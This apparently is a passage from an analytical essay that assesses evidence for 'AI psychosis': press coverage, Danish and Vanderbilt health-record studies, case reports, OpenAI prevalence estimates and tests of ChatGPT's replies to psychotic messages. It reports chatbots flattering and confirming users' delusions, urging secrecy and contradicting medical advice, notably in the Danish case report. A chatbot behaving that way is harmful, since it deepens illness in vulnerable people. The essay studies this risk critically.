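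The Australian medical news site The Medical Republic reported Østergaard's prediction as a research finding. Harrison Dupré had written that Østergaard predicted in 2023 that human-like chatbots "could stand to reinforce delusions and hallucinations" in people prone to psychosis. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* stated that the researchers "found" in the health records that chatbots "were reinforcing delusions and hallucinations" in such people. The rest of the passage follows Harrison Dupré's article so closely that the writer very probably worked from it.

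The phrase "prone to psychosis" comes from the title of the 2023 editorial and was wrongly applied to the patients in the study, who were receiving psychiatric treatment for all kinds of illness. Harrison Dupré seems to have added the hallucinations, since the editorial's title and key sentence mention only delusions.

### Where the name came from

The online encyclopedia's entry on chatbot psychosis also credits Østergaard with the name, stating that his 2023 editorial first suggested the term. A few paragraphs later, it states that "AI psychosis" emerged in mid-2025, when news outlets began reporting on such cases. The later date is much more likely, because Østergaard used "delusions" in the titles of both his 2023 editorial and the August 2025 follow-up, and the passages that journalists quote from them do not contain "AI psychosis".

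The name seems to have developed in public over a few months. The Reddit thread of April 29, 2025 was titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". In mid-June the philosopher Krista Thomason used "ChatGPT psychosis" in the title of a *Psychology Today* column, and at the end of that month *Futurism* used it in a headline. By August 20 the BBC had written that a Microsoft executive was troubled by reports of "AI psychosis".

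Dolan's two headlines show how the name "AI psychosis" became attached to Østergaard. The August 2025 headline opens with "ChatGPT psychosis?" and then says he predicted "AI-induced delusions", which is close to his own wording. The February 2026 headline simply describes him as the scientist who predicted AI psychosis, so readers could easily think he named it.

The term "AI psychosis" fits Østergaard's views poorly because it leaves out the mania he suspected in some of the people in the news. It also sounds like a diagnosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, an academic article from December 2025, avoids this by using the term only as a descriptive label and making no causal claims. *Fortune* ran a headline promising research that "measures how dangerous AI psychosis really is", as though doctors had already agreed on what the condition was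 and only its severity was unknown.

### The press and the editorials

Østergaard and the press also cited each other as evidence. In June 2025, Harrison Dupré quoted his 2023 editorial to help explain what families had told her. In a new editorial in August, he cited the growing press coverage, along with his page views and emails, as reasons to take the hypothesis more seriously. Dolan and The Decoder then presented the new editorial as a sign that his 2023 warning had come true, and cited stories in The New York Times and Rolling Stone as further support.

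Those stories belonged to the same coverage that had prompted Østergaard to write again. Dolan described the emails and the surge of interest in the 2023 editorial, then presented Torres and others as a sign that the danger was "no longer hypothetical". A reader could easily mistake the psychiatrist and the newspapers for independent sources and become more confident than the evidence warranted.

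Only the emails may have been independent of the press, because users and relatives could have written to Østergaard about cases no newspaper had covered. Neither Dolan nor the university makes clear how many of the cases were new.

Academic writing has since drawn on the press coverage too. An abstract in a university repository states that psychiatrists have begun to see patients with psychosis-like symptoms after intensive chatbot use, and cites "Dolan, 2025", apparently the August article. Dolan had described emails and news stories, but no patients examined by a psychiatrist. The abstract also refers to "case reports" of psychiatric crises, one of which appears to be a newspaper article by Anthony Cuthbertson of *The Independent*, not the kind of clinical report Østergaard had asked for.

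Østergaard himself told Aarhus University that "we need to move beyond just having stories from the press". The university's press office then illustrated his argument with stories from *Rolling Stone* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The health records gave him evidence that didn't depend on reporters, because clinicians had written them while treating patients.

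## Has the evidence borne him out?

The evidence has borne Østergaard out only in part. By late 2026, clinicians in Denmark and the United States had recorded dozens of patients whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use, which fits the weaker reading of the 2023 editorial. The evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic consisted of a handful of cases. Nobody had measured how often either happens.

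### The Danish health records

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched 10.7 million patient notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and for ten misspellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT. The notes came from all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. These services cover an area of about 1.4 million people.

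The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes, marked those in which chatbot use had potentially contributed to a patient's symptoms, and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. This left 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Mania and the other categories had fewer than five patients each, and privacy rules barred the researchers from giving exact numbers for these or describing anyone's symptoms.

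The notes also recorded 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 got help with practical tasks. Østergaard nevertheless told Aarhus University that the trials of chatbots as therapists had not impressed him so far, and that he was "fundamentally sceptical" about replacing a trained psychotherapist with a chatbot.

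Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07%, or about one patient in 1,400, but this is not the prevalence of chatbot harm. The 53,974 include patients who never used a chatbot, and presumably some whose only contact with the services came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or a rival product. These factors make the share too low as an estimate of the risk to users. But the two readers counted any case in which a chatbot had *potentially* contributed, and their criteria covered patients whose delusions were about a chatbot. Some of those patients might have been just as ill with a delusion about something else.

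The study does not prove causation either, as the researchers stressed. They could not know how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot, and they had no comparison group from which to estimate it.

Østergaard nevertheless drew firm conclusions from it. He warned people with severe mental illness, predicted that many more cases had gone unrecorded, and argued that letting companies decide whether their own products are safe was "simply too risky". In the paper, he and his colleagues had recommended only that clinicians know about the possible harm and guide their patients, some of whom would probably benefit from using chatbots less. The 38 cases support that advice, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a regulator could prevent among the general public, since all 38 were psychiatric patients.

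He was more careful about the growing number of notes that mention chatbots. He thought part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

### A man with no psychiatric history

In August 2026 Østergaard and one co-author published a case report, the kind of evidence he had asked for a year earlier. The patient was a Danish man in his twenties finishing a master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and he took no drugs or medication. About three months before he reached hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He later said, "It felt as though it knew me." After the assessment he began to write to it far more.

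Over roughly four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to "the Herd", a secret resistance movement whose roots went back to the beginning of the universe. He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT praised these ideas, linked them to news events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He roamed the grounds of the Danish parliament for two days until the security service asked him to leave, and he contacted several prominent politicians.

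His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department eight weeks after they first noticed a change in him. He likened himself to Winston Churchill. When he became agitated and tried to leave the ward, doctors detained and sedated him against his will. He went home on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Three weeks later his delusions had gone, and seven months later he was well and working full-time.

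The patient closely resembles the imaginary one in Østergaard's 2023 warning, who stays up all night with a chatbot and emails Al Gore. But Østergaard had limited that warning to people prone to psychosis, and this man had none of the usual signs of being prone. The case report therefore draws a broader conclusion, that such delusions can arise in people with little predisposition. Its authors "fully agree" with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

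Several details support them. His intense use began about a month before his relatives noticed anything. His psychiatrist read the whole chat log, whereas newspaper readers see excerpts. He had friends and a girlfriend, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights. The expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) said that in many press cases people were staying up all night and cutting themselves off from others, which can harm anyone's mental health.

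But he was also under great strain. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. Some people have a first manic episode at his age with no chatbot involved, and giving a chatbot 200 pages of his diary could itself have been an early sign of mania. He also kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward, where it went on confirming his delusions while he appeared to improve. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so his apparent improvement is not good evidence against the theory that ChatGPT was driving the illness. The authors acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with their fully agreeing that it was necessary. One patient also cannot show how often this happens among hundreds of millions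 of users.

The man mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after his discharge, he read an article in the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*, which had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that, and it settled the diagnosis as mania with psychotic symptoms. The case illustrates Østergaard's point that clinicians overlook such cases. But the press also helped to select it, because the patient already blamed ChatGPT and came forward after reading about others who seemed to have been harmed by it.

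Other published cases have more competing explanations. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old American woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. A chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who had taken several drugs before he became manic. The chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin, both psychiatrists, treated it as one factor among several.

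### Evidence from outside Aarhus

The nearest independent counterpart to the Danish study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Like Østergaard, clinicians there had a suspicion before they had data. They examined the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

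*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) began with 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. It kept only the 73 who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. In 28 of these, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

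The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the total, less than a fifth of the Danish share. The gap is mostly because the two teams counted different things. Counting only the 11 Danish patients whose main problem was delusions lowers the Danish share to 0.02%, which is quite close to the first result. Both figures depend on what clinicians recorded, so both could be far too low.

Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, highlighted that 61% of the cases involved patients in their first psychotic episode (17 of 28, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users). Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three cases, so by their assessment most of the first-episode patients were not healthy people made psychotic by a chatbot. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and become the focus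 of the delusion in six. Most of the 28 had also received psychiatric treatment before, 24 of them as outpatients.

The result still suggests that people are vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. Østergaard had told Aarhus University that a chatbot's agreement is a problem for someone who is still "in the process of developing" a delusion, and a belief that is not yet fixed is presumably easier to strengthen or weaken. But there are more mundane explanations. For example, doctors may ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so hear more about chatbots.

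Bergson and colleagues also noted that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The cases are concentrated in that period, which makes up a little over half of the study, but far more people were using ChatGPT by then.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. A comparison of the three figures shows that the match with the Danish 0.07% is a coincidence.

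| Source | Group counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | Patients with apparent harm of any kind from chatbots | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use seemed to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | All active ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |

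OpenAI's figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it cannot show that the product harmed them. Because the condition is rare, a small error in detection would also change the figure a great deal. If 0.02% of users really showed such signs, and OpenAI's system caught them all but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the company would still report 0.07%. OpenAI warned that its method produces false positives and that the estimate might change substantially. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's numbers, but the two measure such different things that agreement would mean little.

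Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT itself in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 messages expressing symptoms such as paranoia, grandiosity or hallucinations, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. In late August 2025 they sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

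All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, reports give two figures, 26-fold and 43-fold, because the researchers analysed the data both with all versions together and one version at a time. Both are odds ratios. Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) describes the lower one as a difference in likelihood, which overstates it. If, say, 5% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, a 26-fold increase in the odds would mean that about 58% of psychotic messages did, roughly 12 times the rate for ordinary messages.

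The test partly supports Østergaard's explanation that a chatbot strengthens a false belief by agreeing with it. Grandiose messages were among those most likely to get a poor reply, and grandiosity is the theme of his Al Gore example. But a reply could also score badly for failing to notice the urgency or to suggest where to find help. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the researchers plan to examine these failings separately, so the published scores do not show how much of the problem was agreement. One of the researchers, Amandeep Jutla, told Dolan that the results may understate the danger because the team tested single messages, while many of the troubling cases involved very long conversations.

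Newer models may be safer. In OpenAI's own evaluation of difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which was in use when Shen and colleagues ran their test, scored 27% for compliance with the company's standards. The version announced that October scored 92%. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, but Bergson and colleagues also cite independent simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and the later GPT-5.2 was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. The Danish records end in June 2025, so all 38 patients were using older models.

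Hamilton Morrin's group at King's College London expanded its collection of press cases from 17 to 20 for a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which Rachel Sim summarized for the news site Digit. The group is independent of Østergaard, but its cases come from the same wave of news stories he had cited. In Morrin's model, such delusions develop from everyday use, through growing trust, to a fixed preoccupation. Østergaard and his co-author thought the Danish man fitted this model perfectly. He does fit it, but so would almost anyone who used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, then for personal ones, and later became ill.

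### Cause or symptom?

Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis or mania rather than a cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. He began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot only after that.

This is a strong objection to the claim that chatbots generate delusions, but a much weaker one to the claim that they fuel them. Olisaeloka and colleagues think illness may drive people to chatbots, which may then make the illness worse. The 18 "amplifier" cases at Vanderbilt fit that description. So do the chat logs of delusional users in Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), in which chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs.

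If a man stops sleeping for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and spends his nights talking to it, the sleep loss is an alternative explanation for his psychosis. But if he stays up because ChatGPT keeps the conversation going, the sleep loss is one way the chatbot harmed him, a mechanism Østergaard had proposed for mania. Newspaper stories seldom contain enough detail to tell which happened.

Psychiatrists disagree about what the evidence shows. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, treat the phenomenon as more than a hypothesis and want research to move on to mechanisms and ways of reducing harm. Augustin and colleagues, including Morrin, wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established a causal relationship, and that AI might have triggered a psychosis, amplified it or merely been absorbed into it. Østergaard's case report, published two months later, makes it more plausible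 that AI can be a trigger, but it lacks a comparison, as the earlier reports did. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, holds that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots worsen psychosis.

That is correct as far as proof goes. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. Such studies could at least show whether the delusion or the heavy use came first, which clinical notes written after the fact rarely can.

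### Is "psychosis" the right word?

The name is also disputed. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, argue that it "overstates the clinical picture", because the reported cases centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack hallucinations and disordered thinking. Morrin made a similar point in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that the first 17 cases reported in the press did not look to him like a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. His group prefers the term "AI-associated delusions".

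One reply is that delusions are a psychotic symptom, and a patient can have a psychotic disorder without hearing voices. Another is that press reports are a poor guide to a patient's other symptoms. Relatives can show a reporter screenshots of a delusion, but they may not know about hallucinations that nobody mentioned. Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients, seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, so "psychosis" was clearly accurate for them. However, Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, so their sample could not have shown that the word was wrong.

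The objection does not apply to Østergaard's own wording, but the case of his Danish patient shows why the choice of word matters in practice. Doctors were unsure whether the patient had a brief psychotic disorder or mania, and "AI psychosis" would have covered both. The difference affects what they should watch for after he recovers, because people who have had one manic episode often have another.
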